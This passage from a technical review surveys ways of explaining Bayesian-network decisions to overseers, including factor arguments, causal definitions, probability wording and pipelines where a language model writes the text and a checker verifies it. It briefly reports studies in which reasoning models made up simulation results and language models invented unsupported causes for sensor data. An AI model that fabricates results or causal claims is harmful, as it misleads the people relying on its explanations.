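After choosing the findings, the programs choose the paths that connect them to the target. BANTER rates a path by its weakest link, the variable along it that the finding changes least. By default, it considers only paths up to length seven and shows at most five for each finding, preferring the shorter of two equally strong paths. For a woman with abdominal pain, it reports that guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) raises the probability of gallstones from 12.8% to 17.5%. It adds that guarding "is caused by" an inflamed gallbladder, which in turn is caused by gallstones. This wording presents guarding as a sign of gallstones rather than a cause. BANTER takes the wording from phrases that a developer attached to the model's arrows, so its causal claims are only as reliable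 as those arrows.

*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 2022) reports a 1992 trial of INSITE. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each diagnosed ten cases, first unaided and then with ALARM's conclusions. For half of the cases, they could also request explanations from INSITE. They added a new wrong diagnosis in seven of about 65 case readings without explanations, and in one of about 65 with them.

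Suermondt and Cooper used only cases that ALARM had diagnosed correctly, so agreeing with it was always right. Explanations made this good advice easier to accept, but the trial did not test whether they would do the same for bad advice. Participants rated ALARM's model as too simple in 24 readings with explanations and 14 without, which hints at some critical reading, although the difference was statistically weak (p = 0.10).

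### Adding detail in stages

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) adapts INSITE for emergency departments, where users have no time to adjust settings. Its network predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. The explanation begins with the important findings, divided into those that support the change in risk and those that do not. A reader who wants more can see the unobserved conditions next to the target in the network, such as the severity of tissue injury, and then how each finding affects those conditions.

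To choose the important findings, the program starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until at least half of the findings qualify. This guarantees a list of reasonable length, but being on the list is only weak evidence that a finding is important. If a patient has ten findings, the program lists at least five, even if all ten are trivial or only one is decisive. The program also removes findings one at a time, so it has the same problem as INSITE with findings that can stand in for each other. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this because testing combinations would take too long.

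Sixteen clinicians saw ten cases, with an explanation for half of them. The explanations produced no detectable change in trust (p = 0.82), and the clinicians planned the same actions before and after seeing the model's output. For patients who did have the clotting disorder, clinicians rated the risk higher when they saw an explanation (p = 0.048). They liked the opening list but found the most detailed stage too complicated. As in the INSITE trial, the model was right in every case.

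### Arguments that depend on each other

None of these programs deals well with findings that work only in combination. Researchers in law have approached this problem through the theory of argument. Jeroen Keppens distinguished convergent arguments, each of which supports the conclusion independently, from linked arguments, which depend on one another for their strength. Sjoerd Timmer and colleagues developed the support graph, which rearranges part of a network into a series of steps from the evidence to the conclusion, each of the form "these facts together imply that one".

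Keppens later generated written explanations from support graphs, trimming and ordering the graphs before producing sentences. Hennessy and colleagues describe an example for jurors who have acquitted a defendant and then learn of previous convictions. The text is meant to persuade them that the convictions do not make it more likely that hard evidence of guilt exists. An overseer should be wary of facts selected to persuade, because a writer who wants to reassure readers will choose different facts from one who wants them to find mistakes.

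Support graphs also do not separate the contributions of the facts within a step, as Sevilla (2021) points out in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*. A reader learns that three facts led to a conclusion but not whether one of them provided nearly all the support. Sevilla's alternative is the factor argument, a part of a Bayesian network through which evidence changes the probability of the target. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) refined the method and tested it with people in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*.

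### How a factor argument works

A factor argument starts from one or more known facts and passes through the network's probability tables until it reaches the target. Passing through one table is one step. The effect of a step on each possible value of the next variable is

(Σ φ × Δ₁ × … × Δₙ) / (Σ φ)

where φ stands for the entries in the table and each Δ is what the argument has established so far about one of the incoming variables. Both sums run over all values of the table's other variables. The division takes out whatever the table would suggest without any evidence.

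In the step from a positive X-ray to cancer, the top line is 0.9 for cancer and 0.2 for no cancer. The bottom line is 1 for both, because every patient has one result or the other. The effect is therefore 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of cancer.

The step from smoking to cancer uses the table of four cancer rates. For a smoker, the two rates add up to 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and the two chances of not having cancer add up to 1.92. Across all four entries, the totals are 0.101 for cancer and 3.899 for no cancer. Dividing the smoker totals by these gives 0.79 for cancer and 0.49 for no cancer, a ratio of 1.6 to 1 in favour of cancer.

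For longer arguments, the program repeats the calculation, using the result of each step in the next. The effect of a positive X-ray on breathlessness, for example, passes through cancer. The program applies the breathlessness table to the 4.5 to 1 from the first step and gets 1.6 to 1 in favour of breathlessness. If several steps lead to the same variable, the program multiplies their effects.

The strength of an argument is the logarithm of its final ratio. This is a change in log-odds, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The X-ray argument has a strength of 1.50 and the smoking argument 0.48. An argument against the target has a negative strength. If the target has more than two possible values, the program compares the value of interest with the average of the others. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the strengths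 of independent arguments can be added.

As an example of arguments that are not independent, suppose an output is on only if inputs A and B are both on, and each input is on half the time. One of the four combinations of inputs turns the output on and three leave it off, so the odds that it is on start at 1 to 3. If A is on, two combinations remain and the odds are even. Learning that A is on therefore triples the odds, an effect of 3 to 1, and learning only about B has the same effect.

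Multiplying the two effects gives 9 to 1. Applying that to the starting odds of 1 to 3 gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. But when both inputs are on, the output is certain to be on. A reader who saw A and B as two separate, moderately strong arguments could not work this out, so the explanation has to present them together.

Sevilla turns this into a general test, which counts two arguments as independent if the product of their separate effects equals their combined effect. Exact equality is too strict for practical use, so the program allows the two results to differ by up to a set amount of log-odds. Sevilla's examples often use 0.5, which means that treating the arguments separately can misstate the odds by a factor of up to about 1.65.

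The test also identifies findings that matter only in combination with others. In the Asia network, the absence of tuberculosis is not, by itself, evidence about lung cancer. But if a patient's X-ray is abnormal, she probably has one of the two diseases, so ruling out tuberculosis is strong evidence of cancer. BANTER would miss this because it adds each finding alone. Sevilla's program combines the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis into one argument with a strength of 2.98, or odds of about 20 to 1.

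### Searching for the arguments

The program assembles its list of arguments as follows:

1. It finds every path from a known fact to the target that does not visit the same variable twice.
2. It combines these paths into larger arguments.
3. It divides each combination into parts in every possible way, and keeps the combination only if no division reproduces its effect closely enough.
4. It discards any argument that is contained in a larger one on the list.
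5. It sorts the remaining arguments by strength, so that a developer can show only the top few.

In a large network this takes far too long, because the number of paths and combinations grows so quickly. Sevilla and colleagues therefore limit the length of paths and how many the program may combine. They recommend combining no more than two. The program then merges any pair of arguments that still depend on each other, but it is no longer guaranteed to find every interaction. For example, it could miss one where an output needs three inputs at once.

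Even with the limits, Sevilla and colleagues consider the method suitable mainly for networks of around 20 variables with fairly simple connections. It also works only with variables that have distinct categories, so a developer would have to divide blood pressure readings into ranges.

### How far the arguments match the network

The formula for a step's effect is a rule of thumb, and Sevilla and colleagues say it has no clear probabilistic meaning. To check it, they multiplied the target's starting odds by the effects of all the arguments the program had found, and compared the result with a standard algorithm's answer. They did this 200 times on each of seven networks, which had between 5 and 37 variables, choosing the evidence and targets at random.

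The mean error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, depending on the network. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, where 1 would mean that both methods put the probabilities in the same order. Individual errors can be much larger. In Sevilla's earlier tests, the median error was 5 points on the Asia network and 3 on ALARM, but one query in 20 was off by at least 28 points on Asia and 37 on ALARM. Even so, the arguments gave mean errors of 8 points on Asia and 9 on ALARM, compared with 17 and 22 when the evidence was ignored.

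An error of a few percentage points can reverse a decision. The smoker with a positive X-ray has a 13% probability of cancer, but applying the effects of 4.5 and 1.6 to her starting probability of 1.2% gives only 7.8%. The clinic orders a scan above 10%, so an overseer who reconstructed the decision from the arguments would conclude that the program had made a mistake.

The shortfall comes from the smoking argument. The formula gives high and low pollution equal weight, although only one person in ten lives with high pollution. With the correct weights, smoking multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.8.

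Sevilla and colleagues found that the method more typically errs in the other direction, overstating the strength of arguments. In the argument from the X-ray to breathlessness, for example, the method assumes a 50% chance of cancer before the X-ray, although cancer is rare. It therefore estimates that a positive X-ray raises the probability of breathlessness from 30% to 41%, whereas the network gives an increase to only 32%.

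An explanation should therefore take its probability directly from the network and use the arguments only as reasons. The high correlation is some evidence that these reasons point the right way. But it is a comparison of final probabilities across different queries, so it doesn't show whether the arguments within a single case are in the right order. It also covers all the arguments found, whereas a reader normally sees only the strongest.

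### What the first readers thought

Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people from their professional network who worked in computer science or engineering. Two were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. The researchers excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two scenarios from the Asia network, with three explanations of each: a plain statement of how the probability had changed, Kyrimi and colleagues' method, and factor arguments. All three came with pictures of the network.

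| | Plain statement | Kyrimi and colleagues' method | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Participants clearly preferred the factor arguments but did not find them easier to follow than the plain statement (p = 0.47). Some could not see why Kyrimi and colleagues' method had left out certain findings, which is a drawback of being selective without giving a reason. Others complained that the factor arguments went into too much detail.

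These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood. Participants did not have to predict what the network would do, make a diagnosis or spot an error, and none of them were clinicians. They also judged a demonstration network of eight variables, which is small enough that showing every step is still practical. Babakov and colleagues' 2025 study tested the method with members of the general public.

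### Explaining a decision by contrast

Factor arguments explain a probability, but an overseer often has to judge a decision, which can need a different explanation. In the clinic example, the positive X-ray and the smoking pass the test for independence because each multiplies the odds of cancer by the same amount with or without the other. But the decision to scan depends on both findings together, like the output with two inputs, because neither alone raises the patient's probability of cancer past the 10% threshold.

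The explanation "the X-ray raises her risk, and so does smoking" would correctly describe the probability but omit that the scan depended on having both. To explain the decision, a developer should therefore change the facts one at a time and in pairs, and record which changes alter the decision itself.

The question can also narrow the choice of facts. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of social science research, Tim Miller argues that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear only a few of the causes. Suppose a colleague asks why this smoker got a scan when another smoker did not. The answer is her X-ray. If the colleague asks instead why she got a scan when a non-smoker with the same X-ray did not, the answer is that she smokes. Both answers explain the same decision, but ranking its causes by strength would put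 the X-ray first both times.

In a 1989 paper, *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, Sember and Zukerman (2013) contrast the result with what the reader would expect. In their example, a patient has one of three diseases, and new information about causes raises the support for the disease of interest by 10%. A reader would expect its probability to rise, but it falls from 45% to 43% because support for a rival disease has gone up by over 20% and the evidence has almost ruled out the third. Their method explains an expected result in a single sentence, but when the result is unexpected, as it is here, the explanation concentrates on the rival.

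This approach puts the detail where a reader is likely to be puzzled. Sember and Zukerman acknowledge that it leaves out other influences on the result. It is also weak for oversight, because a wrong decision that looks just as the overseer expected would receive the shortest explanation.

### Formal definitions of a cause

Checking whether a decision would change without a certain fact fails to identify a cause when another fact would have led to the same decision. Suppose the clinic's program orders a scan if the X-ray is positive, and otherwise checks for a doctor's request. A patient has both a positive X-ray and a request. Without the positive X-ray, she would still have got the scan because of the request. But the X-ray was the reason for the scan, since the program never checked for a request.

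Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) gives a definition that handles such cases, using the equations of a structural causal model. In a later version by Halpern, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the fact and the outcome both occurred. Second, the outcome would have been different if the fact had been different, if necessary with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the fact meets the first two conditions.

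In the example, the program did not act on a request. If that fact is held fixed, removing the positive X-ray means there is no scan, so the X-ray is a cause. The request is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whatever is held fixed.

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what a person already knows. Roughly, it is a fact that the person is unsure of and that would be enough to bring about the outcome in every situation they consider possible. The same sentence can therefore explain a decision to one overseer but be uninformative to another. A doctor with the file open already knows about the X-ray and the smoking, but she may not know about the 10% threshold.

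The definition is hard to apply because it requires equations, and a Bayesian network has only probabilities. It also counts many things as causes, including both the patient's arrival at the clinic and the clinic's purchase of a scanner as causes of her scan. Choosing which causes to mention therefore requires another criterion.

### The causes people pick and the causes an overseer needs

People narrow the list of causes partly by picking out what is unusual or improper. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, asked people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to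 disagree that the assistant had.

This habit often helps someone check a single case, since an unusual entry in the file, like the clerk's mistaken X-ray, is also the one to verify.

However, a selection should not be judged by how closely it matches what experts would have chosen. Kyrimi and colleagues asked their clinicians to rank the information in each case before seeing the model's output. In 71% of the responses, the explanation contained at least half of the factors the clinician had considered important. Kyrimi and colleagues count this in the explanation's favour, and it does suggest that the model and the clinicians gave weight to similar factors.

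The remaining factors may be more informative for an overseer, though. If a model relies on a factor no clinician would consider, that factor reflects either a real pattern or an error, and someone should investigate in both cases. Kyrimi and colleagues' measure disregarded any extra factors in the explanation, so it could not show how often this happened. One clinician found the output "reassuring when agrees with my prediction", but that reassurance does not help an overseer find mistakes.

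All the programs that rank findings start from the evidence in the file, so they leave out facts that nobody has collected. To cover uncollected facts, the developer has to add a separate calculation, such as the same-decision probability.

Ranking causes by strength can put them in the wrong order for an overseer considering an override. The X-ray is the strongest argument in the smoker's case, but of the two, she could change only her smoking.

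The causes that people find natural to mention are the least useful to an auditor. Seven in ten of the clinic's patients do not smoke, so not smoking is normal, and few people would think to give it as a reason. If asked why a non-smoker with a positive X-ray did not get a scan, a doctor would probably say that her risk was low. But an auditor looking for the pattern needs every such explanation to mention that the patient does not smoke.

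## Writing the explanation with templates or a language model

Once a program has chosen which causes to mention, it has to turn them into sentences. The older method uses templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the names and values of variables. Templates are predictable because they can express only what their designer planned for, but they tend to read stiffly. Language models write more fluently and can answer follow-up questions, but they can add causes that the causal model does not contain.

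### Sentences from templates

Sevilla and colleagues put a factor argument into words one step at a time. The first sentence lists the evidence, as in "We have observed that XRay Result is abnormal." Each later sentence states what the previous step established and how much more likely the next variable has become. The program joins the two with "causes" if the step follows an arrow and "is evidence that" if it goes against one. If several steps lead to the same variable, a final line beginning "All in all" gives their combined effect.

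These two verbs separate the two meanings of "because", but the program chooses the verb based only on the direction of the arrow. In the reversed network, where the arrow runs from the X-ray to cancer, it would write that a positive X-ray causes cancer to become more likely.

Chains that mix the two verbs are also easy to misread. In one of Sevilla's earlier examples, bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes, and her smoking causes lung cancer. Read by itself, the part about lung cancer reads as a statement that she smokes and has cancer, though nobody has recorded that she smokes or found that she has cancer. The later version is worded more carefully, stating only that cancer becomes more likely.

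The program can produce three forms of text. The direct form describes every step, as above. The overview gives only the evidence and the conclusion: since the X-ray is abnormal and tuberculosis is absent, "we infer that" lung cancer is present. With the usual probability tables for the Asia network, the probability of lung cancer in that case is 53%, so an overseer who read only the overview would mistake a nearly even chance for a diagnosis.

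The contrastive form is for intercausal steps, where learning about one cause of an effect changes how likely another cause is. It first describes what the effect alone would suggest, then how the other cause changes that conclusion. In Sevilla and colleagues' example, the X-ray suggests either tuberculosis or cancer. According to the explanation, this usually means lung cancer, and the absence of tuberculosis makes us "strongly more certain" of it.

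If the other cause weakens the conclusion instead, the template replaces "can" with "can not". Take the patient with cancer who turns out to smoke, and suppose the question is whether she lives with high pollution. The template would produce "Usually, if cancer is present then pollution is high. Since the patient smokes, we can not be more certain that pollution is high." The first sentence is wrong, because most patients with cancer do not live with high pollution. Many readers would take the second to mean that we are completely certain. A clearer version would be:

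> Her cancer raises the probability that she lives with high pollution from 10% to 25%. Her smoking lowers it to 16%, because smoking is another possible reason for the cancer. Smoking does not affect the pollution itself.

Sevilla and colleagues showed their participants only the direct form, so their ratings say nothing about the other two.

### Words for the strength of a change

The templates also convert each change in log-odds into a word. The table shows what each band of changes means for a patient who starts with the average 1.2% probability of cancer.

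| Change in log-odds | Word | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Certainly | more than 22,000 | above 99.6% |
| 1 to 10 | Strongly | 2.7 to 22,000 | 3.1% to 99.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately | 1.65 to 2.7 | 1.9% to 3.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly | 1.1 to 1.65 | 1.3% to 1.9% |
| Below 0.1 | Tenuously | less than 1.1 | below 1.3% |

A positive X-ray multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5, which is a change of 1.5 in log-odds. (The scale uses natural logarithms. In base 10 the change would be 0.65, or "moderately".) The program would therefore write that the X-ray makes cancer "strongly more likely". That describes the change fairly, but an overseer deciding whether to act also needs to know that the patient's probability of cancer is still only 5.0%.

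The band for "strongly" is also wide. For this patient, it covers probabilities of cancer from 3.1% to near certainty. The top of the scale has a similar problem with rare outcomes. If a disease affects one person in a million, a finding could make it "certainly more likely" and still leave its probability at about 2%.

Errors in the calculation carry over into the words. The factor argument for smoking has a strength of 0.48, so the text would state that smoking makes cancer "weakly" more likely. In the network, smoking multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.8, a change of 1.03 in the log-odds, which counts as "strongly" on the same scale. The program should therefore choose the word from the network's figures.

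Readers notice when the words don't match the numbers. Babakov and colleagues showed members of the public an example about a car accident, in which the probability of severe damage rose from 12.8% to 55.3%. One part of the explanation ended with the statement that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage. That phrase described one path through the network, whereas the display showed the combined effect of all the evidence, and several participants found the mismatch confusing. Others wanted to know how much each fact had contributed and where the starting probabilities came from.

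It is better to give the starting probability, the change and the result:

> Before the X-ray, this patient's probability of cancer was 1.2%. A positive result is 4.5 times as common among patients with cancer as among patients without it. Her positive result raises the probability to 5.0%, so about 95 in 100 patients with this result do not have cancer.

When an explanation gives two findings, their order affects how important each one looks. For the smoker with a positive X-ray, if the X-ray comes first, it adds about 4 percentage points and smoking adds about 8. If smoking comes first, it adds 2 points and the X-ray adds about 10. The order in which the clinic learned the facts is a reasonable default. If the text has to compare the findings, it should compare how much each multiplies the odds, since the multipliers (4.5 for the X-ray and 2.8 for smoking) are the same in either order.

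### How people read probability words

People disagree widely about what probability words mean, even when they have chosen the words together. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent describes how he and his colleagues agreed to write that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they'd had in mind, the answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

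The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a range of probabilities to phrases such as "very likely". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports that members of the public in 24 countries took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

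Both examples concern words for a probability. A phrase such as "strongly more likely" is even vaguer, because the reader has to guess both the starting probability and the size of the change. A developer who uses such words should therefore print the numbers next to them.

### Text and diagrams

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of presenting a Bayesian network to 20 people. The network was about a murder case, so participants didn't need medical knowledge. They saw the network itself and four explanations of it: a tree of arguments, a set of competing scenarios, a table in three levels of detail (an early version of Kyrimi and colleagues' method), and a text built from stock phrases.

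Participants voted the network and the scenarios easiest to understand. The table got 11 votes for most confusing and the text got eight. Eleven people thought the network gave the most insight, and three thought the text did. The text drew six complaints that its language was unnatural and confusing, but it also got four votes for easiest to understand.

This is weak evidence against text in general. The text came from one set of stock phrases, and the murder case may have favoured the scenario method because it was originally used to demonstrate that method. Butz and colleagues also measured whether people thought they understood, but did not check whether they did. People often asked what the arrows, colours and percentages in the diagrams meant, so a diagram needs its own explanation.

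*Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) describes other studies that reached different conclusions. One found that combining text and graphics improved non-experts' understanding, while another found graphics alone preferable. The paper also cites findings that experts get little or nothing from text and that lay readers may rely on it too much.

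In Babakov and colleagues' study, some participants said their understanding came mostly from the written explanation, with the diagram as support. Some found flowcharts overwhelming without context. In Sevilla and colleagues' study, most participants liked the diagrams that came with the text. When participants were asked which explanations would work well together, 19 of 36 votes went to the factor arguments plus the plain statement of how the probability had changed.

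No format is consistently best, so it is sensible to give an overseer a short text beside a labelled diagram, with both showing the same stage of the calculation. Babakov and colleagues recommend something similar, because their diagrams showed only the final probabilities while the text described the steps. These studies all concern comprehension, and a format that people find clear may still lead them to worse decisions.

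### What a short explanation leaves the reader to fill in

Shorter explanations are easier to read, but they rely more on the reader's assumptions. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a poor explanation used by the Swedish public employment service. In 2020 the service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a new jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to offer. Caseworkers saw a list of ten factors that had influenced each assessment, such as the person's city and how long they had been unemployed. The list did not show whether a factor had counted for or against the jobseeker. One caseworker said it was sometimes impossible to understand "what tilts the scale".

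Adding the direction would help, but the reader would still have to supply a general rule. Berman studied how people explain their judgements in conversation and found that they often leave out a premise. For example, "Her risk is raised because she smokes" omits the premise that smoking raises the risk, and the listener fills it in. The listener may, however, fill in a rule that the model does not follow. In the clinic, "she got a scan because her X-ray was positive" suggests that anyone with a positive X-ray gets a scan, but the program scans a smoker with that result and not the average patient.

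Berman's thesis presents a way to generate such short explanations so that the rules they suggest match the model's reasoning. It works for generalised linear models, which are statistical models that add up a weighted contribution from each factor. In the simplest of them, a factor moves the prediction in the same direction whatever the other factors are, so a reader can safely apply the rule to the next case. In a Bayesian network, a factor's effect may change with the other factors, as it does when one cause explains away another.

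In a design workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the generated explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. This is stronger evidence than ratings alone, but a workshop is a small test and does not show how surgeons would use the explanations at work.

### Dividing the work with a language model

A language model could produce more readable text than any of these templates. The safest arrangement gives it only the writing:

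1. Ordinary network software calculates the probabilities.
2. The program selects the causes and passes them to the language model, with the probability before and after each one. It also states which arrows stand for causes and which relevant facts are missing from the file.
3. The language model writes the explanation from this material alone.
4. A separate check compares every claim with the network and the file. If a claim fails, the program asks for a new draft or falls back on a template.

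Suppose the language model writes the following claims about the smoker with a positive X-ray. The claims are made-up examples, but the mistakes in them are easy to make.

| Claim in the draft | What to compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Her probability of cancer is 13%." | The network's calculation for this file | Correct |
| "She lives in an area with little pollution." | The evidence in the file | Unsupported, since the file does not mention pollution |
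| "Nine in ten patients with a positive X-ray have cancer." | The probability of cancer given a positive X-ray | Wrong: it is 5.0%, and 90% is the share of cancer patients who test positive |
| "If she stopped smoking, her probability would fall to 1.3%." | The kind of question that the figure answers | Misleading: 1.3% is the probability for a non-smoker with the same X-ray |

The last claim is the hardest to catch because its number comes from the network, which gives 1.3% if somebody changes the smoking entry in the file. But last week's X-ray reflects what was in her lungs then, and giving up smoking today would not remove a tumour. A checker that compared only the numbers would pass this claim, so a checker also has to look at the verb and reject any claim about what an action would achieve unless the network supports that calculation.

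*BayesL* (2025) describes a query language that could help with the fourth step. Users can query a probability, test whether one variable depends on another, or try a what-if scenario without altering the network by hand. Turning a sentence into the right query remains difficult. A developer could use a second language model for that, though it may make its own mistakes, or require the first model to label each sentence with the fact it came from.

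Human writers need this check too. In one worked example, Sevilla lists the absence of bronchitis among the observations, but begins the second argument of the sample explanation by stating that the patient has bronchitis. Comparing the explanation with the listed observations would have caught the error.

Some systems also let the language model supply the factors. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model proposes the factors that bear on a yes-or-no question, and explicit Bayesian calculation then combines them. This leaves a record that an auditor can follow, but a correct calculation can still use a factor that is irrelevant to the case. *ANCHOR* warns in its impact statement that invented structure may carry through into the Bayesian model, and that a system that answers "unknown" less often may give confident wrong answers instead.

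### Whether language models can do the calculations

Language models used to be too poor at probability to be trusted with the first step, but that has changed, at least for models that can reason at length before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with an invented science so that the models could not rely on memory. Each invented world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received all the relevant probabilities, chose experiments, saw the results and reported how probable each class now was. Filbry and colleagues compared its answers with the exact probabilities.

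Five models did badly when they answered without reasoning first. On average, the final probability they gave the correct class was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that updated its probabilities exactly and chose its own experiments. Three of the five could also reason before answering, and when they did, their answers came close to the exact ones. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

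A harder version had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and the reasoning models tended to make up simulation results. Given a programming tool, Gemini wrote a working simulation, and its answers were nearly as good as those from the reference calculation. Newer models are stronger than those tested, so a current one with such a tool would probably handle a network of five variables easily.

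There are still good reasons to calculate the probabilities separately. Network software takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. More importantly, the explanation has to give the number the deciding program used. If a language model calculates its own number and gets it right, it could hide an error in the program.

Language models can also be inconsistent across cases. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a broad outcome and a narrower one within it. When each question went into a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of contradiction. Within a single conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma, a smaller Google model. A program that explains each file in a new conversation would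 be using the less consistent setup, so an auditor who compared the files could find differences that came from the language model rather than the patients.

### A chat assistant for breadmakers

Twitchell and colleagues tried most of this arrangement in the French breadmaking industry. Their network covered 27 measurements of dough and bread, such as stickiness and volume, from 287 baking tests. An algorithm learned the arrows between measurements, but the team ruled out any that ran backwards in time, such as from baking to kneading.

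Users could redraw arrows, estimate the effect of an intervention, or test whether two variables were independent. Ordinary software did the calculations, and ChatGPT-4 put the results into words, with no automatic check of what it wrote.

Three modellers and one agricultural researcher, who stood in for the industry's experts, gave feedback in three sessions of about an hour each. They found the assistant useful for keeping track of their tests and summarising the results, but far too wordy. One participant said, "The answers from the chat are too long for me." Its answers were less useful on breadmaking itself, and one participant noticed inconsistencies in how it interpreted variable types. The quality of the answers also depended heavily on how the prompt described the network, including whether the variables had French or English names.

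One reply shows how wordiness can lead to unsupported claims. A test had found that the colour and thickness of bread were related, even among equally crispy loaves. The assistant reported this correctly, then added that adjusting the process to change the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. Twitchell and colleagues criticise the reply for its length, but it also makes a causal claim that the test doesn't support. Longer baking might well change both, whereas brushing the crust with egg would presumably change only the colour. A baker could still act on the claim, even though the word "might" makes it hard to call false.

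The study had only four participants and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how often such things happen. It also did not test whether the assistant helped anyone find a fault in the network or make better bread. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one told to be brief would probably be less tiresome. Turning an association into advice is the more serious problem, and a larger study has measured it.

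### How often language models invent causes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, examined 14,922 explanations that language models wrote using data from students' phones and other sensors. The models had to explain what might have happened on 829 days when a student's activity, sleep or mood had fallen well below that student's recent level. The data usually could not show the cause, so the right answer was often that it could not be determined.

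Each model explained each day six times, once for each combination of three data sets and two prompts. The first data set contained basic data on activity, sleep and mood. The second added signs of social contact and phone use, and the third also included context such as deadlines or location. One prompt only asked for an explanation. The other told the model to stay within the evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty where the evidence was weak.

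Zhu and colleagues looked for what they call "epistemic overreach", which means implying more than the evidence can justify. They measured it with 16 yes-or-no questions. Three concern causes: whether the explanation names an unsupported cause, treats an association as a cause, or describes a mechanism that nobody observed. The others cover missing data, overconfidence, timing errors, and unsupported claims about health or state of mind. An explanation's score is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes", so 0 is best and 1 is worst.

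With the simple prompt, average scores were between 0.14 and 0.17 in the three collections of student data, or a little over two faults per explanation. Causal errors were the biggest problem. The answer to the three questions about them was "yes" 39% of the time in one collection and about 30% and 33% in the others, so at least that share of the explanations contained one of the three errors. Typically, a model described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal. It rarely got the order of events wrong.

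Telling the models to stay within the evidence lowered the average scores by 37% to 42%, but the effect depended heavily on the model. The ranges below cover the three collections.

| Model | Simple prompt | Told to stay within the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.08 |

The instruction cut GPT-5-nano's score by about 60% but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. It reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues also point out that cautious wording does not make up for missing evidence. For example, "This may reflect stress" still introduces stress when nothing in the case suggests it.

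Giving the models more data did not reliably improve their scores. With the simple prompt, the average score stayed flat in one collection and fell in the other two. Llama accounts for much of that fall. In one of those two collections, its score dropped from 0.12 to 0.02, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.19 to 0.22. The highest average scores came from the collection that included students' own classes and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give a model material for a plausible story without showing that the story is true. This is a reason for a system that explains a causal model to give the language model only the selected causes.

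The scores are approximate because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the 16 questions. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 100 explanations and, for 75% of them, agreed on whether there was any overreach. Their agreement rate doesn't show how often Claude was right.

All three models that wrote the explanations are small, so these rates should not be applied to the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those may do much better, especially at following the stricter instruction, but that needs to be tested. Llama, the smallest of the three, overreached least, apparently because it stayed close to the data and added less narrative. A more fluent model can go wrong in more ways here, and its errors may be more convincing.

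The study also had no causal model behind the explanations, so its results apply to language models that have to find the causes themselves. Supplying the causes should reduce invention, but the breadmaking assistant shows that it does not eliminate it. Zhu and colleagues did not test checking each claim after the explanation is written, but they list this among the stronger measures to try next.

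They also recommend that explanations separate what somebody observed, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude. For the smoker with a positive X-ray, this could read:

> The program ordered a scan because it puts this patient's probability of cancer at 13%, above its 10% threshold. The average patient's probability is 1.2%. Knowing that she smokes raises it to 3.2%, and her positive X-ray raises it to 13%. Neither finding alone would have led to a scan. The file does not record whether she is short of breath. If she is not, her probability is 7%, which is below the threshold for a scan. These figures cannot show whether she has cancer or, if she does, whether smoking caused it.

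A template or a language model could produce this text, and a program could check every number in it against the network before the overseer reads it.

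## Explaining agents that act over time

The clinic's program makes one decision per patient, but a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions, each depending on what its software predicts will happen next. The car may change lanes to arrive sooner because it predicts that the car ahead will brake for a turn. An explanation of the lane change has to cover the car's goals, the expected consequences and what other drivers are likely to do. The overseer may also need the explanation while there is still time to stop the plan.

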